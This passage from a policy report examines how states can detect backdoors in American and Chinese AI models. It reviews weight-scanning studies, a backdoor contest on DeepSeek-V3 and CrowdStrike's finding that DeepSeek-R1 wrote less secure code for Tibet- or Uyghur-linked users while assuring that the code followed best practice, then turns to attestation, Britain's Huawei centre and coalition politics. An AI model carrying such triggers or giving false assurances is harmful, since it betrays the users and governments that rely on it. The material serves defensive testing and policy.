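Some newer methods look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compared fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model with the original. A program summarised the changes in the weights on one page, and a language model read the page along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and 7 of 320 clean ones.

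This method would suit a ministry that pays a contractor to adapt Qwen and wants to know whether the contractor added anything else. It cannot show that Qwen itself is free of backdoors, because it needs an original that the ministry already trusts. It also flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, the small sets of additional weights that are the cheapest way to fine-tune a large model. The same reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 when it read a page comparing what the original and adapted models would write.

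When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, a reviewer with Bulut's rates would flag about 22 clean updates for each backdoored one, and someone would have to investigate them all.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the models. The models were again very small, and an attacker who knew the ranking rule could make the trigger rank lower.

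*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested larger models. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 114 models that researchers had altered and 103 public models that they had not. It flagged 56 percent of the altered models, called 41 percent clean, and cleared 96 of the 103 unaltered ones. The researchers also built an automatic detector from the clues that such audits use. It caught 32 of 35 altered models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the altered models came from three originals, so the detector might do worse on models derived from a different one.

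#### A contest with 671 billion weights

In a more realistic test, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and invited the public to find them. Entrants got the complete weights, a hosted service that also returned activations, and a small model to practise on, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

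According to Jane Street's summary, which tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Given the board, the model would work out the next position. The team that zxsimon belonged to had found strings that made this model behave oddly, but the strings were unrelated to the board. The team had also briefly tried Microsoft's approach on the practice model, as well as an Anthropic method that looks for signs of deception in the activations, but neither helped.

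These entrants knew that each model had a backdoor, and they could compare it with the original DeepSeek-V3. A ministry that downloads a new flagship model has neither advantage. The contest suggests that a tester can have a model's weights and still be far from knowing what they contain. It doesn't prove that the remaining triggers were impossible to find, because a state could assemble a stronger team than amateurs working to a deadline.

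IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, reached a similar view after a programme that began in 2020. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that statistical checks on weights are fast but become much less effective on large models. Methods that search for the trigger itself worked better but needed far more computing. The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident from its training data and that an attacker can use like a planted trigger. A tester who finds one may not be able to tell whether someone put it there deliberately.

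### DeepSeek-R1's code for Tibet

The best-known evidence against a Chinese model raises that question of intent. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike, which gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase about who the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the phrase with each task and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It ran the model's weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the result.

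When the prompt contained no such phrase, 19 percent of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent in relative terms, or about eight percentage points. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, often after drawing up a full plan in its reasoning. Western models almost always agreed to write it.

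The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the phrase produced 250 answers, and if those answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time. Across 120 altered versions, even a model with no bias would be expected to show three or four such gaps. However, CrowdStrike found significant effects for several phrases, and they clustered around Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which is harder to attribute to chance. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Its errors would explain the pattern only if they were more common in the politically sensitive versions.

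CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to meet this requirement may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected the code it writes. If so, the insecure code is a side effect and not a backdoor, but a programmer in Lhasa would still get the same faulty login page.

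A country that uses both American and Chinese models can run this kind of test itself, because the tester chooses the phrases. Malaysia could ask a Chinese model to write code "for the Malaysian tax office" and for an unnamed tax office, compare the results, and give the same tasks to American models. It would need about 410 answers to each version, more than CrowdStrike collected, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent.

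### Suspicion in both directions

There seems to be no public proof that a government has planted a backdoor in any American or Chinese model. Researchers and contest organisers planted the triggers in these experiments, and CrowdStrike doubts that the behaviour it found was deliberate. The forum post *AI Sleeper Agents* likewise reports no known sleeper agents outside the laboratory. The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find and an intelligence service that found one might not disclose it.

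Chinese officials have their own reasons for suspicion. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Snowden documents are much stronger evidence than the accusation against Nvidia, but both concern hardware, and neither shows that anyone has tampered with a language model.

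American testers can download Kimi's weights, but Chinese testers can't easily determine whether a closed American model has a backdoor because they have no weights to examine. CAISI has a mandate to look for backdoors in "adversary" systems, so a country that uses both American and Chinese models and wants the American ones checked too will have to find another institute or check them itself.

The more useful comparison is between weights on a government's own machines and a hosted service.

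| Question | Weights on the government's machines | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government search for a trigger? | Yes, though nobody has shown that scanners work on the largest models | Only by sending prompts |
| Can the model change after the test? | Not if the checksum stays the same | Yes, and the customer may not notice |
| Can the developer single out one customer? | Only with a trigger that recognises the customer | Yes, because it knows whose account sends each request |
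| Can outsiders tamper with it? | Yes, by posting altered copies for others to download | Only by getting into the developer's systems or training data |
| Who repairs a backdoor? | The government has to find and install a replacement | The developer can fix it for everyone at once |

The most serious difference is that the operator of a hosted service can single out a customer. Without needing a backdoor, it could give one ministry's account a different model or a hidden instruction, and no test from another account would reveal it. There is no evidence that Anthropic or Moonshot has done this, but a government that rents a model has to trust that the company won't and that nobody will order it to.

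Open weights are safer on most of these points, provided the government downloads them from the developer and has staff who can examine them. This favours Chinese suppliers only because they publish more of their best models. A tester can scan an American model with open weights, such as Amazon Ergo, as freely as Kimi.

### Limiting the damage

No test can rule out a backdoor, so a government has to set up its systems so that one would do little harm. IARPA recommends several layers of protection for this reason, and Microsoft describes its scanner as one component among others. Suppose a tax office uses Kimi to read letters from the public and help write software.

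The strongest protection against leaks is to run the model on machines with no internet connection. A trigger in a taxpayer's letter might still activate a backdoor, but the model couldn't send the records out over the internet. The office should also use a checksum to confirm that the installed model is the one it tested. Isolation doesn't prevent wrong advice, and it isn't available with a hosted model.

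Narrow permissions limit what the model can do inside the network. The agent that reads letters needs access to only one taxpayer's file at a time, and it doesn't need passwords or the power to approve refunds. If it drafts a refund, an official who can see the original claim should approve it. These limits also help against agent hijacking, which doesn't require a backdoor, so they are worth having even if no model has one.

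Rewording letters before the model reads them would break up some trigger phrases. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often still work. Rewording also wouldn't remove a trigger that depends on the letter's subject.

The office should treat code from a model like code from an unknown contractor. Automatic scanners can catch common flaws, and a programmer should read anything that handles logins, encryption or network connections. Some checks work whatever triggered the backdoor. In Bulut's experiments, the backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address, and when that address differed from the correct one by a single character, the reviewing model missed it in all 12 cases. A list of permitted addresses would catch that change every time, because software compares the characters exactly. The network should enforce the same list, since a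 program can assemble an address while running.

A country that uses both American and Chinese models can also have a model from one side check the work of a model from the other. An attacker would then have to compromise both models or plant a flaw that the reviewer overlooks. Suppose the office's scanners and programmers miss 20 percent of planted flaws, and the second model also misses 20 percent. If their mistakes were independent, only 4 percent of the flaws would get past both. In practice, they will tend to miss the same subtle flaws. If the second model misses half the flaws that the others miss, 10 percent get through.

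Two models can also share weaknesses, because both were trained on many of the same web pages and one may have been trained on the other's answers. The reviewer should therefore see the code and the specification but not the first model's explanation of why the code is safe. In CrowdStrike's Tibet example, DeepSeek-R1 produced faulty payment code with an assurance that it followed best practice.

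Using Claude to review the tax office's code means sending that code to an American company, which creates a new leak while guarding against another. For sensitive code, the office could instead run Amazon Ergo on its own machines, though it is a weaker reviewer.

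## Britain's Huawei evaluation centre, 2010 to 2020

Britain spent ten years inspecting Chinese telecommunications equipment for flaws, with far deeper access than foreign testers get to closed AI models. In 2005 BT, which runs much of the country's telephone network, signed a contract with the Chinese company Huawei, and other operators also bought its equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine this equipment. Britain is a close American ally but depended on a Chinese supplier, and HCSEC is the closest precedent for a hedging state that wants to test foreign AI models in depth.

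### Who paid for the centre and who controlled it

Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre had 22 staff in January 2013, all of them British, and 39 by the end of 2019.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2013), in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure*, objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. It wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the centre's staff. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could use the company's internal database of known defects, which outsiders almost never see. The UK Government's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (December 2013), agreed with GCHQ because Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders, and the centre needed full access to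 the code and the engineers to do its job.

The review tightened supervision instead. GCHQ would take the lead in appointing senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would report on the centre every year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, came to chair the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Officials and network operators also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed.

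The NCSC approved the list of products to test and judged the quality of the technical work. Auditors from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while the operators protected their networks, and it did so once in 2019.

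### What the inspectors found

The table draws on the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) and its next two reports, each of which covers the previous year's testing.

| Year of testing | Products evaluated | Flaws and other issues reported | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | A "significant number" | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred | Limited assurance |
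| 2019 | 42 | Significantly more than in 2018 | Limited assurance |

"Limited assurance" meant the board could not be confident that Britain could contain the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. Many of the flaws were serious but elementary, such as default passwords and weak encryption. Others were stack overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than fits, which may let an attacker run code.

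The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) compares two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Each extra copy is another place where engineers have to fix a known flaw. The newer version had only 6 full and 17 partial copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

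The centre also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory. About 11 percent were to unsafe variants, which do not check whether the data will fit. In some places, programmers had redefined a safe function's name so that it ran an unsafe one. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

The NCSC nevertheless attributed the defects to poor engineering, as the 2013 review had, and did not believe that they came from interference by the Chinese state. This was a judgement it could not prove, because a competent saboteur would make a planted flaw look like a mistake, and such a flaw would be hard to distinguish among several hundred real mistakes. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee that the software ran to over a million lines and that nobody could be certain of finding everything in it. For the operators, repairing the flaws mattered more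 than knowing why they were there, since any attacker who found one could use it.

The NCSC attributed the 2019 increase in flaws found to the centre's better methods and to a few badly written components, so the increase did not show that Huawei's software was getting worse. The reports also could not show whether equipment from Ericsson or Nokia was any safer. According to *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, the centre may have allowed Britain to examine Huawei more closely than any other supplier. A Chinese model with open weights can likewise look worse than a closed American one because testers can examine it more closely.

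Huawei accepted the criticism. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* called the findings "vital input" for a programme to improve the company's software, which had an initial budget of $2 billion. The NCSC saw no credible plan for spending the money. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off other security checks.

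The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) was more positive about individual repairs. During 2020 Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but testing had not changed how the company wrote its code, and the overall quality of its software had not improved.

### Matching the inspected code to the installed software

Programmers write readable source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, the file that a machine runs. The centre inspected source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If Huawei had built them from different code, the inspectors would have been reading the wrong program. The centre therefore tried to establish what engineers call binary equivalence, by building each product from the code it held and showing that the result was equivalent to Huawei's binary.

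The centre first tried to match Huawei's source code to the binary in 2011, but failed because Huawei's headquarters had sent only part of the code. Huawei did not supply all of it until 2017. The centre and Huawei then worked on four trial products and rebuilt one reliably, but no operator could install that version because it depended on other software that British networks did not have. At the end of 2018, eight years after opening, the centre had still not matched the code to the binary for any product running in a British network.

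The cause was Huawei's messy production process. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different binaries from the same source code. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, but only through special projects for Britain. Britain's four mobile operators were also using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version. Even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors had read the right code, which might still contain many flaws.

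This problem almost disappears for a government that runs open weights on its own machines, because it can use a checksum to confirm within minutes whether the installed file is the one it tested. But the checksum will change if a ministry compresses or fine-tunes the model. If four ministries each adapt Qwen, someone will have to test four different files, just as the centre had to analyse every version of the base station. The software that serves the model also needs its own checksum.

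But Britain's inspectors could read Huawei's source code, whereas a ministry with Kimi's weights has only the finished model. The nearest equivalent to source code is the training data and the programs that processed it, which developers rarely share. A matching checksum proves that the ministry is using the file it tested, but that file could still contain a hidden trigger that the tests missed.

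### Proving which model a hosted service runs

Customers of a hosted model have no file to check, so researchers have proposed that the provider's hardware should prove which model produced each reply.

Their methods use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such hardware can show someone far away which code and data it has loaded. The hardware computes a digest of both (a checksum that is practically impossible to forge) and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

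*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to a language model in three steps. When the service starts, the hardware computes a digest of the weights and signs a statement σₘ containing it. Before the model processes a request, the hardware signs a second statement, σᵢ, which fixes the user's input. After the model has replied, the hardware signs everything together:

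proof = Sign(σₘ, σᵢ, s, y, n).

Here s is the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), y is the reply, and n is a random number chosen by the person checking, which stops the provider from reusing an old proof. A ministry would compare the digest in σₘ with the one recorded when it tested the model. If the two differed, the ministry would know it was getting a different model. It could also detect an added instruction if it knew which system prompt to expect.

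The ministry still needs to know that the digest belongs to the model that passed its tests. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the secure hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the digests of the model and the test to the score. When the model later goes into service, the hardware runs it only if its digest matches the one in the statement. A government could then rely on the result without holding the weights, which might make a closed developer more willing to agree.

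*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that attestation moves trust to the hardware manufacturer and the party that checks the signatures. Intel and AMD, which make two of the main systems, are American. A government that feared American tampering with Claude would be relying on an American company's signature to rule it out. If a Chinese provider served Kimi on Huawei's chips, the signature might have to come from Huawei.

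Many existing systems also record only how the machine started up and leave the model out of the digest. The proof would not cover filters that run outside the protected area either, so it might not have revealed the new filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026.

No leading provider seems to offer such proofs to ordinary customers yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon rent out secure hardware but do not extend it to their hosted model services, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document anything similar. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required such proofs. A small state probably could not impose that requirement alone, but it could ask for the proofs in a contract.

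### Why Britain removed Huawei

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the restrictions applied to it and delayed some of its testing tools. In January 2020, after ministers had read two reports offering only limited assurance, Britain still decided to let Huawei stay. It kept the company out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped at 35 percent its share of the access network, which connects phones to the rest of the system.

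On May 15, 2020, the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei by requiring companies anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using American tools to make chips Huawei had designed. The rule also appeared to stop Huawei from sending affected products and binaries to its own evaluation centre. The NCSC concluded that as long as this lasted, Britain's strategy for managing the risk was "not viable".

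By November, Huawei and the NCSC had solved the access problem by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the American list. But Huawei would still have to redesign its equipment. It could use other companies' chips, although Washington could easily block those next, or develop chips without American tools, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. The centre would have had to examine the new designs and the untested tools used to develop them, and there were too few specialists to hire. The NCSC expected that gaining confidence in such equipment would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

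On July 14 ministers banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027 (UK Government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). Johnston (2020) reported in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years. The NCSC had advised against faster removal because rebuilding national networks in a hurry would be more dangerous than keeping the old equipment. Broadband operators got up to two years to make the transition, because without Huawei they would have depended on a single supplier.

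Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described the decision as giving in to pressure from Washington and from Conservative members of Parliament. The timing supports him, since the government already knew about the bad code when it let Huawei stay in January. The Oversight Board also had no part in the July decision. But the NCSC's technical argument was more than a pretext. Although the sanctions revealed nothing new about the equipment already in the network, they changed the product that Britain would have to test next and made it much harder to assess. Huawei's record also gave little reason to trust a rushed redesign.

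### What a hedging state could copy

Huawei funded the centre but did not get favourable reports, and the auditors found no major threat to the centre's independence. Their smaller findings show where a supplier could still apply pressure. In 2019 Huawei received three reports on minor flaws before the NCSC or the operators did. In 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of nine requested pieces of hardware. The letter allowing the director to manage the centre's money and staff expired that December, and Huawei was slow to replace it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products to test that year, which the board considered unacceptable.

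A government could therefore let an AI developer pay for testing, as long as the government chose the models and the senior staff and saw the results no later than the developer did. It should also collect the money in advance, so that the developer cannot delay payment when it dislikes a report.

Countries testing AI models would find it harder to get the same depth of access. Huawei agreed to it largely because British approval could help it win customers elsewhere, as the Intelligence and Security Committee recognised. Anthropic has much less to gain from approval in Kazakhstan. Even Britain could not always get Huawei to accept the centre's findings. In 2016 the centre described many of the faults in Huawei's build process, and the company rejected the findings, but later work confirmed them.

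Because the centre was part of Huawei, it had access but was also exposed to the American sanctions. A state-owned institute would avoid that risk. But the United States continues to press its partners over Chinese technology, so good test results may not be enough for a country to keep a Chinese supplier.

Open-weight models are less vulnerable to such pressure than base stations. Sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips and spare parts, but they cannot alter a model file already on a ministry's server, and the file does not wear out. Switching to another model also costs far less than replacing equipment on thousands of masts, although the ministry would have to repeat its tests.

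AI models, however, change much faster than Huawei's products did. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each product at least once every two years, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. Repairs also differ, because Huawei's engineers could rewrite a faulty line of code, while a model's bad answer doesn't come from any single line in its weights. Retraining the model to correct one fault may introduce another.

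Britain also needed this access from only one foreign supplier. A state that wanted to examine closed American models as deeply would probably need consent from both their developers and the US government.

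## Kazakhstan, Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates under pressure to choose

Britain removed Huawei from its 5G network because American sanctions in 2020 made the company's future equipment too hard to assess. In August 2026 it emerged that the United States was preparing to ask its partners to make a broader choice, between its own AI coalition, Pax Silica, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had launched a month earlier. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also deal with both the United States and China. None of the four countries seems to have published a safety test that compares named American and Chinese frontier models.

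### What Pax Silica's signatories agreed to

Seven countries, including Britain, South Korea and Singapore, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on December 12, 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). They include India, the UAE and Kazakhstan, but not Malaysia.

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is mostly about investment and supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and "frontier foundation models". The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and cooperate to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". They do not promise to avoid Chinese models or stay out of other organisations, and the Declaration does not cover testing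 models or accepting each other's test results.

The Declaration could still help a tester, because it says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. An institute in Astana could quote this when it asks for an American model with the safeguards off. But the Declaration is not binding, and Britain and South Korea had both signed it six months before the June 2026 order cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

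In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists three areas of cooperation: regulation that favours innovation, joint research and infrastructure work, and private investment, including access to "trusted AI models". A coalition can call a model trusted because its developer comes from the right country, whereas a testing institute would base that judgement on the model's results.

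*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a State Department call for projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The call seeks a system to verify and speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, beginning with Panama's ports, so this first money is not for testing.

### What WAICO's founders joined

WAICO is a treaty organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Russia, signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more had signed by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Brunei, Iran and Georgia (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

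The agreement comes closer to testing than Pax Silica does. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through it article by article, lists among WAICO's functions aligning governance rules and technical standards, promoting interoperability and supporting open-source AI. The agreement covers only civilian uses. Testing is not on the list, but a common format for reporting test results would fit under technical standards, and WAICO's governing Council can set up subsidiary bodies.

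The Council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. If it tries and fails to reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 29 members, 20 have to attend and 14 have to vote in favour if nobody abstains. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20.) But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so a very small group could adopt WAICO's first standards before most signatories have a vote. This gives countries that care about testing rules some reason to ratify early.

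A member of WAICO must give at least a year's notice before leaving, whereas a signatory of the non-binding Declaration can withdraw at once. If Kazakhstan ratified the agreement and Washington then told it to leave WAICO, it could not formally do so for at least a year.

China's most direct offer on testing came from outside WAICO. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in Geneva that invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation resources, according to Tanner and colleagues. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places. Some could go to future testers, although the pledge reserves none for them.

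### The letter to 35 countries

*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters story of August 14, reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries they could not belong to both coalitions. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. Under the draft, signing the Declaration was a commitment that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China. It was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement, but Tanner and colleagues count the United States among them, which would leave 34 recipients.

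An American official argued to Martina that a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an organisation that China had designed to promote a competing one. Washington also hoped to deny China resources for building the most advanced AI. Kazakhstan's membership in both caused particular alarm because the country has critical minerals that the United States wants.

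The case for making countries choose is reasonable for minerals and chips, because supplies that go to one side are unavailable to the other. It is weaker for testing, since an institute that downloads Kimi and looks for faults gives China nothing it doesn't already have. Washington would have more reason for concern if the same institute had an American model without its safeguards and also worked closely with Chinese laboratories, because methods and access could pass from one project to the other.

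The draft was a change of tone. When Pax Silica began, the State Department called it "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", in a statement carried by LatestLY. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a partnership can welcome new members and still forbid them to join a rival. But the Declaration gave no indication in June that Kazakhstan would be unable to sign WAICO's agreement in July.

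Washington does not seem to have sent the letter in that form. Reuters could not establish when it would go out or whether officials would amend it first, and bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* also described it as unsent. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) reported no public evidence as of September 10 that Kazakhstan had received such a demand. Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups on October 22, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. American diplomats may have delivered the message privately, or the department may have dropped it.

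A country expelled from Pax Silica would lose its share in the coalition's joint investment projects. Expulsion alone would not cancel an export licence or close an OpenAI account, because other officials and companies control those. The threat becomes serious for a tester only if Washington makes access to chips or models conditional on a country's choice of coalition.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's two best-known national-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are both built on weights published by the American company Meta, according to RUSI. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu to 165,000 teachers in Kazakhstan. If the United States cut off access, Kazakhstan could keep using KazLLM and Sherkala but would lose ChatGPT Edu.

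Chinese AI enters Kazakhstan mainly through joint projects. Four days after the Reuters story, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for scientific research, and the two countries are also working on specialised models for managing water, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

Kazakhstan has an AI ministry, an AI law in force since January 2026 and engineers who have trained a model with 70 billion weights. It appears to have no public programme for testing foreign frontier models, and it isn't a member of the international network of testing institutes. It has the hardware for such tests, since both national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips and sixteen of these chips could hold a compressed version of Kimi K3. A small team at a Kazakh university could test how well Kimi,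 ChatGPT and KazLLM answer questions about Kazakh benefits law without special access.

Washington's influence is greatest over chips. Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence before it could launch its first supercomputer. It now plans a far larger site, the Data Center Valley at Ekibastuz, where the American developer Firebird and Nvidia are involved in a $10 billion plan for 100,000 accelerators. During President Tokayev's visit to Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. Much of that total is for things other than AI, but The Times of Central Asia lists projects with Huawei and at Data Center Valley among the agreements.

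This overlap may cause more trouble than membership in WAICO. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, if Chinese customers took up a large part of Ekibastuz, everyone on the site could lose their supply of Nvidia chips, including a testing institute that rented a few servers.

Kazakhstan has some bargaining power. In *Kazakhstan*, Kassenova (2026) calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power, but one with oil, uranium and a position between Europe, Russia and East Asia that others value. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist quoted by Haidar (2026) in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, thinks the country is unlikely to stop working with China on AI. He thinks much depends on whether Washington makes alignment with the United States a condition of further partnership.

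### Malaysia

Malaysia has never signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so the draft letter threatened it less directly. It has probably signed WAICO's agreement. Magliveras writes that most members of ASEAN were among the original 29. Four of the eleven members can't have been, because Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, and Vietnam and Brunei signed two weeks later. If he is right, at least six of the other seven, which include Malaysia, signed.

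Malaysia's civil service relies heavily on an American model. In 2025 the government began giving 445,000 public officers access to Google's Gemini as part of their office software. In May that year, a deputy minister said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators for a national AI system that would also use China's DeepSeek. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day, and the trade ministry said the project was a private company's. Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules.

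The former trade minister's idea of neutrality, buying from both Nvidia and Huawei, has become difficult. Buyers headquartered outside the United States now need an American licence for Nvidia's advanced chips, and Huawei's chips carry a risk under American law. A Malaysian tester may find it easiest to rent accelerators from an American-owned data centre in Johor, the southern state where much of the industry has settled. That would work for testing Kimi's Malay, but less well for test questions that must stay secret. An institute that ran Kimi on Huawei's chips instead should first check that its set-up reproduces Moonshot's published scores.

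Malaysia has had a National AI Office since December 2024 but seems to have no public programme for testing American and Chinese frontier models. It could begin with Gemini, which its officials already use. Testing whether Gemini quotes Malaysian tax rules correctly requires only ordinary accounts and people who know the rules.

### India

India joined Pax Silica before Kazakhstan did. It is not in WAICO, although its BRICS partners Brazil, Russia and South Africa are. Indian media presented Pax Silica mainly as a semiconductor club, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the State Department had always described it as more about AI. The difference matters to a government that wants help building chip factories but has not decided whose AI models its ministries should use.

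India has been cautious towards both American and Chinese models. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers, because of the risk to confidential documents. The same week, the technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's open weights on Indian servers. Both decisions aim to keep government data in the country. India has also funded national models and offered developers subsidised use of more than 38,000 accelerators.

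Of the four countries, only India has a national AI safety institute, which it announced in January 2025 and built as a network of universities and research bodies. The institute is not a member of the international network of such institutes, and it does not seem to have published dangerous-capability tests of named American and Chinese models. This seems to reflect its priorities more than a lack of resources. India's subsidised accelerators would be more than enough to run Kimi K3, and its universities could supply reviewers for languages that no foreign institute is likely to cover well.

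India is less exposed to the November chip rule than Malaysia because it is not one of the five countries the rule singles out. American companies also want India's customers and engineers, so a sudden cut-off would hurt them, but they could do little to stop one, as Anthropic found in June. India's exposure would grow if its chip and data-centre plans depended on American partners that also wanted a say over its use of Chinese models.

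### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has gone furthest in giving up Chinese equipment to get American technology. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE and US governments announced an AI partnership and plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is one of the tenants.

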